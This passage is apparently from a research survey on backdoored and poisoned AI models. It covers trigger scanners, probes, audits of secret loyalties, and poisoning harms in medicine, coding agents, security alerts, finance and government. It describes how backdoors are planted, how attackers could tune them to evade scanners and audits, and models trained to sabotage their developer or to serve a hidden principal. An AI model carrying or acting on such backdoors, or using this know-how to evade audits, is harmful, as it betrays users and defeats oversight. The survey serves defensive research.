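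The four detectors with perfect scores were tested on models whose backdoors worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. But 12 models are too few for a firm conclusion, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

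Detectors also had trouble with unfamiliar models. Several teams' programs did well on one round of image classifiers and poorly on the next. Clean models caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that work much like triggers, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. The other main approach, inspecting the weights for unusual statistics, was faster but became less effective as models grew. The programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues write that the range of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

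Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that avoids searching through all possible text. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model seems to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
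2. It collects strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its usual ones.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings on further prompts and reports the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

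The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models.

The scanner's task is easier than guessing triggers at random, partly because an approximate trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors. An attacker could train the model further to ignore approximate triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against such models.

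The scanner's developers looked mainly for fixed strings that models had learned in fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a broader trigger, messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger defined by subject and tone leaves fewer traces than a fixed string, although all the texts came from a single setting, so this did not test the complete scanner.

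The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models also doesn't establish that the false-alarm rate is low, since by the 3/*n* rule it could be as high as roughly 20%. The rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose a site offers 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 87% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. That is still useful if someone has time to examine 109 models, and a recovered trigger makes this easier because anyone can try it.

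A detector can also run while people use the model. The attacker has to present the trigger eventually, so the defender doesn't have to guess it. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect when one of its sleeper agents was about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on the scale that TrojAI used, even when the researchers built them from general examples without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

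Reese and colleagues found that probes scored 0.998 on average when the attacker's text had always come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it had come at a random point later. Recognising a trigger also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor can be removed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control what the model then did.

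### What auditors need to see

Most of these methods require the weights, but many outside auditors can only send queries. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report that auditors succeeded only with access to the weights and the training data, and that the one team limited to queries failed. One failed team is weak evidence that queries can never be enough. Access to the data clearly helps, though, because an auditor who can search the training examples may find the hidden goal described there.

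Cruder problems are easier to find. In January 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which pre-release audits caught a model that its researchers had trained to openly sabotage the company. A more careful model might recognise the audit as a test and behave well because of it. The auditor would then have to make the test look like ordinary use.

### Secret loyalties

The hardest case for auditors may be a secret loyalty with no fixed trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the person or organisation that such a model serves its *principal*. An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor chooses the signal and the response in advance, whereas one who plants a full secret loyalty chooses only the principal, and the model works out how and when to serve it. For example, a model loyal to a drug company might leave an unfavourable trial out of a summary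 for one doctor and recommend the company's product to another.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* arranges cases by how broad a range of circumstances the model acts in and how freely it chooses its actions. A model that praises one politician when given a password is close to an ordinary backdoor, while one that constantly watches for chances to help that politician is at the far end. Many cases fall in between.

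*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why the usual detectors may fail when a model acts on its own judgment of the situation. A program that reconstructs triggers would have nothing to reconstruct. But auditors can test for possible beneficiaries one by one, because only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people would plausibly want a loyal model and be able to get one, whereas a trigger can be any string. Teaching a model to pursue someone's interests in unfamiliar situations probably also takes more data than teaching it a fixed response, which gives the developer more chances to notice the tampering.

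Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a limited form of such a loyalty and tried to detect it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. Many of the conversations showed the model refusing in similar situations, such as when the act would benefit a different politician, which made the loyalty much more selective. The finished models showed it in about 70% of new conversations with the right circumstances, at most 2.5% of those without them, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

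The auditors could only query the models. They used five methods, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the beginning of an incriminating answer for the model to complete. None of the methods worked when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty was possible, or when they also knew what circumstances activated it but not which politician it served. When they knew the politician, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others succeeded rarely or never. Petri, a program that uses an AI agent to audit models through conversation, could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the politician and the activating circumstances. Even then, the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so auditors need to compare a suspect model with a clean one before concluding that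 it has a secret loyalty.

Each method had only 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge, and by the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 30 rules out only rates above about 10%. But the zeros recurred for every method and every model, so the true rates are probably well below that. A more serious limitation is that the models often failed to show their loyalty in Petri's conversations even under the right conditions. The auditors may therefore have missed a behaviour that would also have been rare in practice. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable, which would harm more users and might also give auditors more evidence to find.

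They suggest that an auditor could test every plausible principal in every plausible set of circumstances, but expect the computing to be too expensive for any reasonably broad search. With 50 principals, 100 sets of circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, the audit would take 100,000 conversations. A large developer could probably afford that, but guessing the right circumstances seems harder.

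The corruption was much easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations and had another AI model rate random samples for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the conversations were poisoned, five of the seven top-rated samples came from the attacker. When 3.1% were poisoned, one of the three top-rated samples did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. The attacker's examples were easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence. The same monitor would probably not have flagged the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to teach a model to answer in German.

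Inspecting the weights might succeed where queries failed, but Lamerton and Roger did not try it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that loyalty to a politician may be hard to distinguish from the ordinary knowledge of that politician that any good language model has. The paper also describes a problem with monitoring the model in use, which is that someone with access to the training process could corrupt the monitor too. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

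### What a clean result justifies believing

The more likely a corrupted model is to fail a test, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that a model it downloaded contains a backdoor. If the model passes a held-out test, the chance is still about 1%, because a backdoored model would almost certainly pass too. If it passes a scan that catches 87% of backdoors, the chance falls to about 0.13%.

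That second figure assumes the attacker used the kind of backdoor the scanner's makers tested. If there is an even chance the attacker used a kind the scanner cannot detect, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor only to about 0.6%. An attacker can also run a published scanner before releasing the model and keep changing the backdoor until the scan comes back clean, so a clean scan does little to rule out a backdoor from an attacker that careful.

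The held-out test still measures how often the model is right about patients like those in the test, which the hospital needs to know. A hospital that uses the model only through a supplier's website can't run the scan. Its own tests can show that the model handles ordinary cases well, but to learn about any hidden behaviour it has to rely on what the supplier knows about the training and is willing to disclose.

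## What harm could follow in medicine, software, finance and government?

A corrupted model harms people when someone acts on its output, or when it has permission to act by itself. How bad the harm gets depends on the field. Fields differ in who supplies the training data, how soon people notice an error, whether they can undo it, and how many people one model reaches.

| Field | Who supplies the data | When people notice an error | Can they undo it? | Reach of one model |
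|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Web authors, hospital staff, patients | Sometimes at once, sometimes after years | Often not | One hospital, or hundreds |
| Software | Anyone who publishes code or a model | At once for deleted files, perhaps never for a subtle flaw | Files yes, leaked secrets no | Everyone who uses the agent or the programs it writes |
| Security monitoring | The security team or an outside supplier | Perhaps only after a break-in | Rarely | One organisation, or all of a supplier's customers |
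| Finance | Customers, criminals, bank staff | Days or weeks for fraud, months or years for credit | Usually, with money | One bank's customers, or several banks' |
| Government | Agencies, contractors, the public | Depends on whether the people affected can see the decision | Payments yes, military action no | Up to a whole population |

These judgements are rough. In laboratory experiments on medicine, software and finance, researchers have measured what corrupted models write or do. None of the experiments affected a patient's treatment or a company's working systems, so any claim about injuries or losses is a projection.

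### False medical articles in pretraining data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether false articles on the web could make a language model spread harmful medical claims. They simulated the attack by replacing some of the text in The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, with false articles during training, without publishing any on the web.

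They first worked out which parts of The Pile an outsider could have tampered with. According to the article's supplement, the exposed parts include web pages from Common Crawl, code from GitHub, discussion sites and video subtitles, because no expert checks what people post there. The researchers counted PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, as safe. They also counted Wikipedia as safe because its volunteers correct most errors, though the researchers mention the well-timed edits that Carlini and colleagues described. Most of the medical terms they searched for were in PubMed's articles and abstracts, but a significant share came from Common Crawl. Depression, stroke and blood pressure came up most often. Names of particular drugs were among the rarest terms, which should make those drugs easier targets.

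The false articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and separate experiments dealt with vaccines. In one round, the researchers trained a clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' text. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion weights on 105 billion tokens, and tested poisoned shares as low as 0.001%.

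To measure harm, researchers gave poisoned and clean models short openings to complete, such as the name of a medical condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". They read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could harm a patient. The poisoned models were more likely to produce harmful passages, even when only 0.001% of their training data was poisoned.

Even this small share had an effect without a trigger. The researchers measured how often the models wrote something harmful, and that rate can rise while most answers stay correct. The models were also small and had learned only to continue text. A hospital would use a much larger model that had gone through fine-tuning and safety training, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain.

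The researchers used a commercial language model to write 50,000 of the articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. In a training run of 105 billion tokens, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or 1,750 such articles, which would cost about $3.50 at that price. Getting them into the dataset is harder than writing them. If they survived selection only as often as the comments Graf and colleagues planted, an attacker would need about 1.3 million attempts. Someone with a respectable-looking medical website would probably need far fewer.

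### Why medical tests missed it

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the public tests that developers routinely use for medical models. Most of these tests consist of multiple-choice exam questions. A model can pick the right answer about a drug and still write something dangerous about it in a paragraph.

The tests also cover the whole of medicine, so few questions concern any one subject. MedQA has 1,273 questions in its English test set. If 13 of them concerned the poisoned topics and poisoning made the model get six more of those wrong, its score would fall by about half a percentage point. The standard error of a score near 50% on this test is 1.4 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance. Models this small probably do badly on exams for doctors even when trained on clean data, so their scores have even less room to fall.

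Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking a model's answers instead. Another language model, GPT-4, breaks each answer into statements that link two things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program then looks for each statement in a *knowledge graph*, a database of such links, and treats any it can't find as potentially harmful. The graph contains 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships.

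The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of warnings that are correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of the warnings were correct. That share would be much lower in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer than in a test. If half the test passages were harmful, for example, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a hospital where one answer in a hundred was harmful would get about 24 false warnings for every correct one, and its doctors would soon stop reading the warnings.

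The check also depends on what the graph contains. When the researchers tried another medical database, the check recognised only about 11% of true statements. An early version tended to confuse a denial, such as "aspirin does not treat" a certain kind of stroke, with the opposite claim, so they added a step to detect negatives. The check could still flag a correct answer about a new drug if the graph is out of date. A graph of relationships would probably also miss a wrong dose of the right drug. It would probably miss an omitted warning too, because everything the answer does say may be true.

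### Fine-tuning on poisoned answers about patients

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of bad fine-tuning data. They took real patient notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and had a language model write normal and harmful answers to them. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations, or asked for unnecessary scans. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on either the normal or the harmful answers and gave them patient notes.

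| Share of patients for whom the model recommended | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3 70B, clean data | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| A harmful drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The models behaved in much the same way on patient summaries from a second source. Newer models were no more resistant than older ones.

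These effects are much larger than those in the experiment with The Pile, but the attack also used much more poisoned data. Yang and colleagues found that it needed a substantial number of poisoned examples and grew stronger as their share increased. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Someone who slips a few false records into a hospital's data could not expect similar effects. The results apply better to a hospital that buys a whole dataset from a dishonest supplier, or downloads a model that such a supplier has already fine-tuned.

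The damage would also be easy to see, because it needs no trigger. A hospital that read 50 of the poisoned GPT-4o's answers about vaccination would find about 40 that did not recommend it. A general medical exam is a poor substitute for reading those answers. Yang and colleagues describe the differences in exam scores as negligible, and the model poisoned to recommend too many scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. But the model that discouraged vaccination scored 69.9% on one exam, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a gap of more than three times its standard error. A hospital would still have missed this drop unless it had a clean version for comparison, since 69.9% is not an alarming score by itself.

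Fine-tuning on poisoned answers also produced larger extreme values in the weights than fine-tuning on clean ones, which may become a way to detect such tampering. When the researchers shrank the largest values, the share of successful attacks on X-ray recommendations fell from 100% to 72%, but other tasks improved less, so this is not yet much of a remedy.

An attacker who controls the model's instructions wouldn't have to tamper with its training. With a malicious prompt, an unaltered GPT-4o recommended vaccination for only 6.5% of patients. Corrupting the training makes more sense for someone who can't change the prompts, or who wants the behaviour to persist after the hospital has checked the prompts.

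### A hypothetical radiology case

Abtahi and colleagues open their analysis of health-care AI with a hypothetical case. An insider adds about 250 altered images to a million training images for a radiology model, or 0.025% of the total. The model then misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Because the errors look like familiar inequalities in health care, nobody suspects tampering until researchers examine old records years later.

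The 250 images might not be enough, because the model also learns from correctly labelled scans of the same kinds of patients. If the million images included 5,000 correctly labelled early cancers from that group, the 250 false ones would be outnumbered 20 to one and might change little. If they included only 300, the model would learn from almost as many false examples as true ones. Small or neglected groups of patients would therefore be the most exposed.

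The argument about access is more convincing. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who maintain patient records and research coordinators all add to medical data as part of their jobs, so a dishonest one would not need to break into a system to tamper with it.

The claim that such errors could last a long time is also convincing. Suppose a hospital sees 20 early lung cancers a year in one group and normally misses four. A corrupted model doubles this to eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more misses in about 3% of years, so a hospital that watched 30 combinations of disease and patient group would expect about one false alarm a year. Ten hospitals that pooled their records would see about 80 misses instead of 40, which chance could hardly explain. Privacy laws in the United States and the European Union protect patients, but Abtahi and colleagues point out that they can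 restrict this kind of comparison, which makes a poisoned model harder to find.

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that it would take 6 to 12 months to discover an attack on a model that detects pneumonia, more than a year for a pathology model that several hospitals train together, and three to five years for a system that helps allocate organs for transplant. They expect the transplant case to take longest because few patients receive transplants and the results take years to appear, but they have low confidence in that estimate.

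### Where a doctor could step in

A doctor can stop a model's harmful answer only if they see it in time and can judge it independently. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the model's output may catch a tumour the model missed. But if the hospital uses the model to filter out scans it classifies as normal, the radiologist never sees the scans with missed tumours.

Abtahi and colleagues suggest running the current model alongside its two previous versions and models from other companies. Radiologists would review cases where the models' results differ, especially if the differences were concentrated in one group of patients. Nobody has tested this in a hospital or worked out what it would cost. It would fail if the older versions were trained on the same poisoned images.

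*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when a system can change records, a clinician approve each important change first. For example, an assistant might draft discharge instructions and prepare changes to a patient's medication, but a doctor would have to agree before the medication list changed. This should work well against an obviously wrong prescription but less well against an omission, because a doctor who reads only the draft has no sign that something is missing. Omissions may be the more common danger, because doctors use AI mainly to summarise research and paperwork.

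Goh and colleagues also recommend testing models on cases typical of the hospital and on long problems that require clinical reasoning. They expect these tests to reveal a poisoned model's faulty logic more readily than exam questions do. That sounds plausible for false medical beliefs, but they report no experiment comparing clean and poisoned models on such tests. The tests would also miss a backdoor if the test cases didn't contain its trigger.

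### Coding agents that run an attacker's commands

A corrupted coding agent can delete files or send data to a stranger by itself, usually with the same permissions as the user, whereas a corrupted chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article, warns that poisoned datasets and altered models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably this can work. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, corrupted two open models after pretraining. The models have 4 billion and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary user's own hardware. The agent was meant to delete the user's project, leak every command the user typed, or open the computer to remote control when a trigger appeared in a file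 or other material it read during its work.

They tested the agents on five real open-source projects not used in training. The most heavily poisoned models carried out the harmful action in 84% to 95% of trials, depending on the model and the action, and almost never did so without the trigger. With half as much poison, the attacks succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials. They also tested the leaking attack with even less poison, at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The agents never carried it out on these projects, though some did on tasks like those in their training.

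An outsider who can place only a few examples in someone else's dataset would therefore struggle to repeat this attack. Someone who publishes a corrupted model doesn't have that problem but has to persuade people to download it, and a good benchmark score would help:

| | Smaller model, clean | Smaller model, corrupted | Larger model, clean | Larger model, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on tasks in a command-line terminal | 31.0% | 35.6% | 40.9% | 36.5% |
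| Score on repairing real Python projects | 42.9% | 40.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Attack success | – | 96.2% | – | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues emphasise that a corrupted model can outperform the clean original, which would give people a reason to choose it. The smaller corrupted model outperformed its original on one of the two benchmarks. The larger one did worse than its original on both, mainly because it timed out more often, and a careful buyer might have rejected it for that reason alone.

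The attack also worked when the same corrupted models ran in different *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. In an experiment with one of the harmful actions, it succeeded in 97% and 91% of trials with Claude Code, the harness used to prepare the training data. The rates fell to 74% and 77% with a harness called Pi, and to 37% and 63% with OpenAI's Codex. An attacker who doesn't know which harness a victim uses could still use the same attack, though it would be less reliable.

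Some harmful actions are easier to notice than others. A developer whose project disappears will know immediately, and can restore it if there is a copy elsewhere. Leaked commands are worse because they may contain passwords, and the agent can finish the user's task without reporting the leak. A user who approves each command has a chance to stop a harmful one, but may stop reading the requests if the agent asks too often. The study did not include such supervision, so its success rates apply to agents that work alone.

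An attacker could also corrupt a model without poisoning its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a short harmful instruction in a capable agent. The strongest AI agents could also detect such edits by finding anomalies in the weights, which is encouraging for anyone with access to the weights.

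### Could web pages corrupt a coding agent?

Syros and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the fine-tuning, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed control of only some of the pretraining text. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor survived, and when it worked, the agent produced a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

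The attack succeeded most often when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could already appear on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to place a trigger there. With this trigger, the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 600 million. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in other material, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

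The 92.7% success rate allows for 32 attempts, which makes the attack look more reliable than it would be on a single occasion. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would need to be only about 8%. But an agent may encounter the trigger many times a day, and one success could be enough for the attacker.

In ordinary tests after pretraining, the corrupted models' average score was within one percentage point of the clean models' at every size, and they almost never produced the command without a trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model still produced the command for 1.4% of requests containing the rare string. That figure is close to zero and comes from one training run.

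Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, which a monitoring program can recognise and block before it runs. They did not show that poisoned web pages could teach an agent to write a different, well-hidden flaw into each program. Such flaws would be harder to notice and would reach everyone who used the program, so a colleague who reviews the code before release may be the last person able to stop them.

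### Security alerts that nobody reads

Some organisations use language models to sort security alerts, which may number in the thousands and are mostly harmless. A corrupted model could dismiss the few that reveal a break-in. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested this in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, using 1,000 invented alerts, 15% of them malicious. To poison the data, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice and labelled them harmless.

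| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy after clean fine-tuning | 96% | 86% |
| Accuracy after poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Alice's malicious alerts dismissed after clean fine-tuning | 20% | 71% |
| Alice's malicious alerts dismissed after poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a security team might still choose such a model because it is far more accurate than the original. But the clean Qwen3 model already dismissed most of Alice's alerts, so the poisoning accounts for only part of that model's 100% dismissal rate.

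More seriously, the published accuracy figures don't show whether the poisoned models still caught attacks from other users. Because 85% of the original alerts were harmless, a program that dismissed every alert would have been right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than either poisoned model. If the poisoned models missed other users' attacks too, a security team would soon notice that its model never found anything. The experiment demonstrates that mislabelled alerts can make a model miss one user's attacks, but not that the model still performs well on everything else.

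A person would have to look at the alerts the model dismisses, since the ones it passes on get attention anyway. If the model dismisses 20 alerts caused by an intruder, a team that reviews a random 1% of dismissed alerts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Reviewing 5% raises the chance to 64%. The team could also keep a simple rule that sends certain alerts, such as those about known password-stealing tools, to a person whatever the model decides. Without some such check, the organisation might not notice the intruder until after data is stolen, and it can't undo the theft.

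### Fraud and credit

A bank's fraud model is much like an alert sorter. It selects payments for investigators to review, and they rarely look at the rest. The following argument is based on how such models learn, not on a measured success rate.

Fraud models learn from past payments, and banks label many of these according to whether customers complain. If a thief uses a stolen card, its owner complains and the bank marks the payment as fraudulent. But a criminal who opened the account has no reason to complain about payments between accomplices, so the bank may record them as legitimate. Criminals can therefore add misleading examples with only a customer's access, as spammers could with SpamBayes. Each payment takes them time and money, however. Rare payment patterns would be easier to corrupt than common ones, which also occur in many correctly labelled cases.

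Victims of ordinary card fraud often notice within days or weeks, and the bank can usually refund them. Banks can also cap the size of payments that a model may approve alone, which limits the loss from each mistake; medicine has no equivalent cap. The cap protects banks less well if several of them buy the same model and criminals exploit its weakness at all of them on the same day.

If a corrupted credit model approves bad loans, the lender may find out only when borrowers stop paying, months or years later. If it refuses good applicants, the lender may never find out, because people who don't get a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Appeals to a human loan officer can correct some wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, since those borrowers won't appeal. To find both kinds of error, a lender has to reexamine a random sample of approvals and refusals, and perhaps grant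 a few loans that the model would refuse.

### Government and the attack of 2028

Governments face all these risks, since they run hospitals, buy software and pay out money. They also have opponents who can wait a long time before acting. In a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne use a fictional Chinese attack on a coding agent to show how much could go wrong.

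In the story, the agent adds flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as certain comment styles or government contractors' naming habits. The flaws, such as rare failures in the code that checks a user's identity, are subtle and infrequent enough to pass for normal mistakes. Within weeks, millions of engineers are using the agent, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code it writes. Chinese intelligence then takes control of financial, military and industrial systems. When the developer discovers the corruption after nine months, nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so organisations rewrite years of work.

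Experiments support some steps of this story better than others. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive from pretraining into a finished agent, and that a trigger can be a recognisable kind of text instead of one exact string. The agent in the story has to recognise a national style of programming, which is much broader than a company's name in a file path, and invent a suitable flaw for each program. Hubinger and colleagues' models learned to write insecure code after a trigger, but the researchers had trained them directly to do so.

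The story is least clear about how the attackers use the flaws. If the flaws are no more common than ordinary mistakes, the attackers have gained few extra ones to exploit, and they would still have to find each one in private code that they can't read. A predictable type of flaw would be easier for the attackers to find, but also for investigators once they understood the attack. The investigators might then be able to repair the affected code without rewriting everything, especially if they still had the corrupted agent to study.

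Banerjee and Aarne also have doubts. They suggest that the attackers might have to use a secret phrase, or require two signals at once, such as American code and the name of a particular agency, to keep so broad a backdoor from showing up in the developer's tests. Either solution reduces the attack's reach, so the version most likely to succeed would do much less damage than the one in the story.

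They also think some other attacks are unlikely or manageable for now. A foreign state has little reason to make American models less capable overall while weapons don't depend on them, though this could change. They consider political bias the least worrying form of deliberate corruption, because ordinary testing can reveal it. They judged that models did not yet have the abilities needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but this judgement is the most likely to become outdated because agents have improved quickly.

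In government, some errors are harder to notice than others. Someone who receives the wrong benefit payment can complain, and the agency can correct it. But an intelligence analyst may find nothing wrong with a summary that slightly understates an opponent's strength, because each sentence could be defensible. Someone would have to compare many summaries with their sources to notice the slant. Banerjee and Aarne also mention that a backdoor could make autonomous weapons ignore targets with a certain marking. An operator could overrule such a weapon only if they recognised the target independently and in time.

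## How much damage comes from mistakes rather than attacks?

Documented mistakes in training data far outnumber confirmed attacks on it. Such mistakes can damage a model or undermine the evidence that it works. These counts come mostly from published research, because outsiders can inspect public datasets and methods but usually not the data behind a commercial product.

### Wrong labels

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that tobacco companies released because of lawsuits. Researchers use it to train and test models that sort documents into 16 types, such as letters, memos and invoices. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 types, and most of the others belonged to a different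 type. Some of these errors are a matter of judgement, because the dataset's makers published no definitions of the types and Larson and Leach had to write their own.

The errors followed a pattern. Only 1.5% of résumés had a wrong label, compared with 31% of letters, and 84% of the letters that the reviewers moved to another type were memos. Consistent errors like these teach a model a false rule, whereas random errors partly cancel out. The test pages contained the same errors, so a model could raise its score by repeating them. LayoutLMv3, one of the most accurate models, gave the old wrong label on 76% of the 1,166 test pages whose labels the reviewers had corrected, and the right label on 16%.

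Larson and Leach then retrained the models on cleaned data. On RVL-CDIP's own test pages, this raised accuracy by at most four percentage points for the seven models that use only the page image. On 1,002 pages from other sources, the same models gained 10 to 16 points. LayoutLMv3 gained 13 points there, almost all of them on handwritten pages. It recognised less than a third of these pages when trained on the original labels and 93% after the correction. The classical limit on damage from bad examples applies only to new inputs of the same kind as the training data, so it does not cover losses like these.

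Older audits found lower error rates. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Software flagged labels that differed from a trained model's predictions, and paid workers checked the flagged examples. This method misses errors that the model has learned, which is why Larson and Leach had people look at every page.

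Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 6% of the labels commonly used for testing in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) put the figure at 11.1%, using a newer project in which people relabelled every picture from scratch. Another relabelling project gives 15.7%, and the two projects agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the pictures, so the exact rate depends on how strict the reviewers are.

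Wrong test labels distort a model's score without changing its weights. They can do more harm when developers look for difficult examples. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found that 61% of the pictures all of them got wrong were mislabeled. A developer who gathers "hard" examples this way gets mostly mislabeled pictures, and training on them would probably teach the model the wrong labels.

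### Test examples that the model has already seen

*Data leakage* means that information from the test reaches the training process, so the test score no longer measures how well the model handles new cases. Leakage may not make the weights worse, but it removes the developer's main reason for trusting them.

In RVL-CDIP, 35% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, often the same printed form filled in differently. Among product specifications, the share was 82%. Models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a duplicate. Those pages might have been harder, so Larson and Leach also tested image models that had never trained on the dataset. These did about equally well with and without the duplicates, which suggests that the trained models had benefited from seeing the duplicates in training. With corrected labels,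 this advantage was 0.9 to 3.1 points. That is small, but successive versions of the leading models on this dataset differ by less than one point.

Leakage can happen without copied examples, when test data is used to make choices about a model. Suppose a hospital tests ten models on 200 patients, and each has a long-run accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 84%, and the hospital will overestimate its accuracy. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured effects of this kind on 2,047 datasets. On the scale that TrojAI used, where 0.5 means guessing, reporting only the best of several training runs that differed in their random numbers added 0.045 to the score, while using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008.

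The same paper reports that a 2023 review found leakage in 294 published papers across 17 fields, and that the reviewers' list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. These totals don't give a rate, since they come from people who went looking for the problem. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that the accuracy reported for such models rose with the severity of the leakage. The five studies with little leakage reported an average accuracy of 80%.

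Leakage is easy to overlook because the only sign of it may be an unusually high score. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) discusses one example, tests in which the same people appear in both the training and the test data.

### Clues that happen to match the answer

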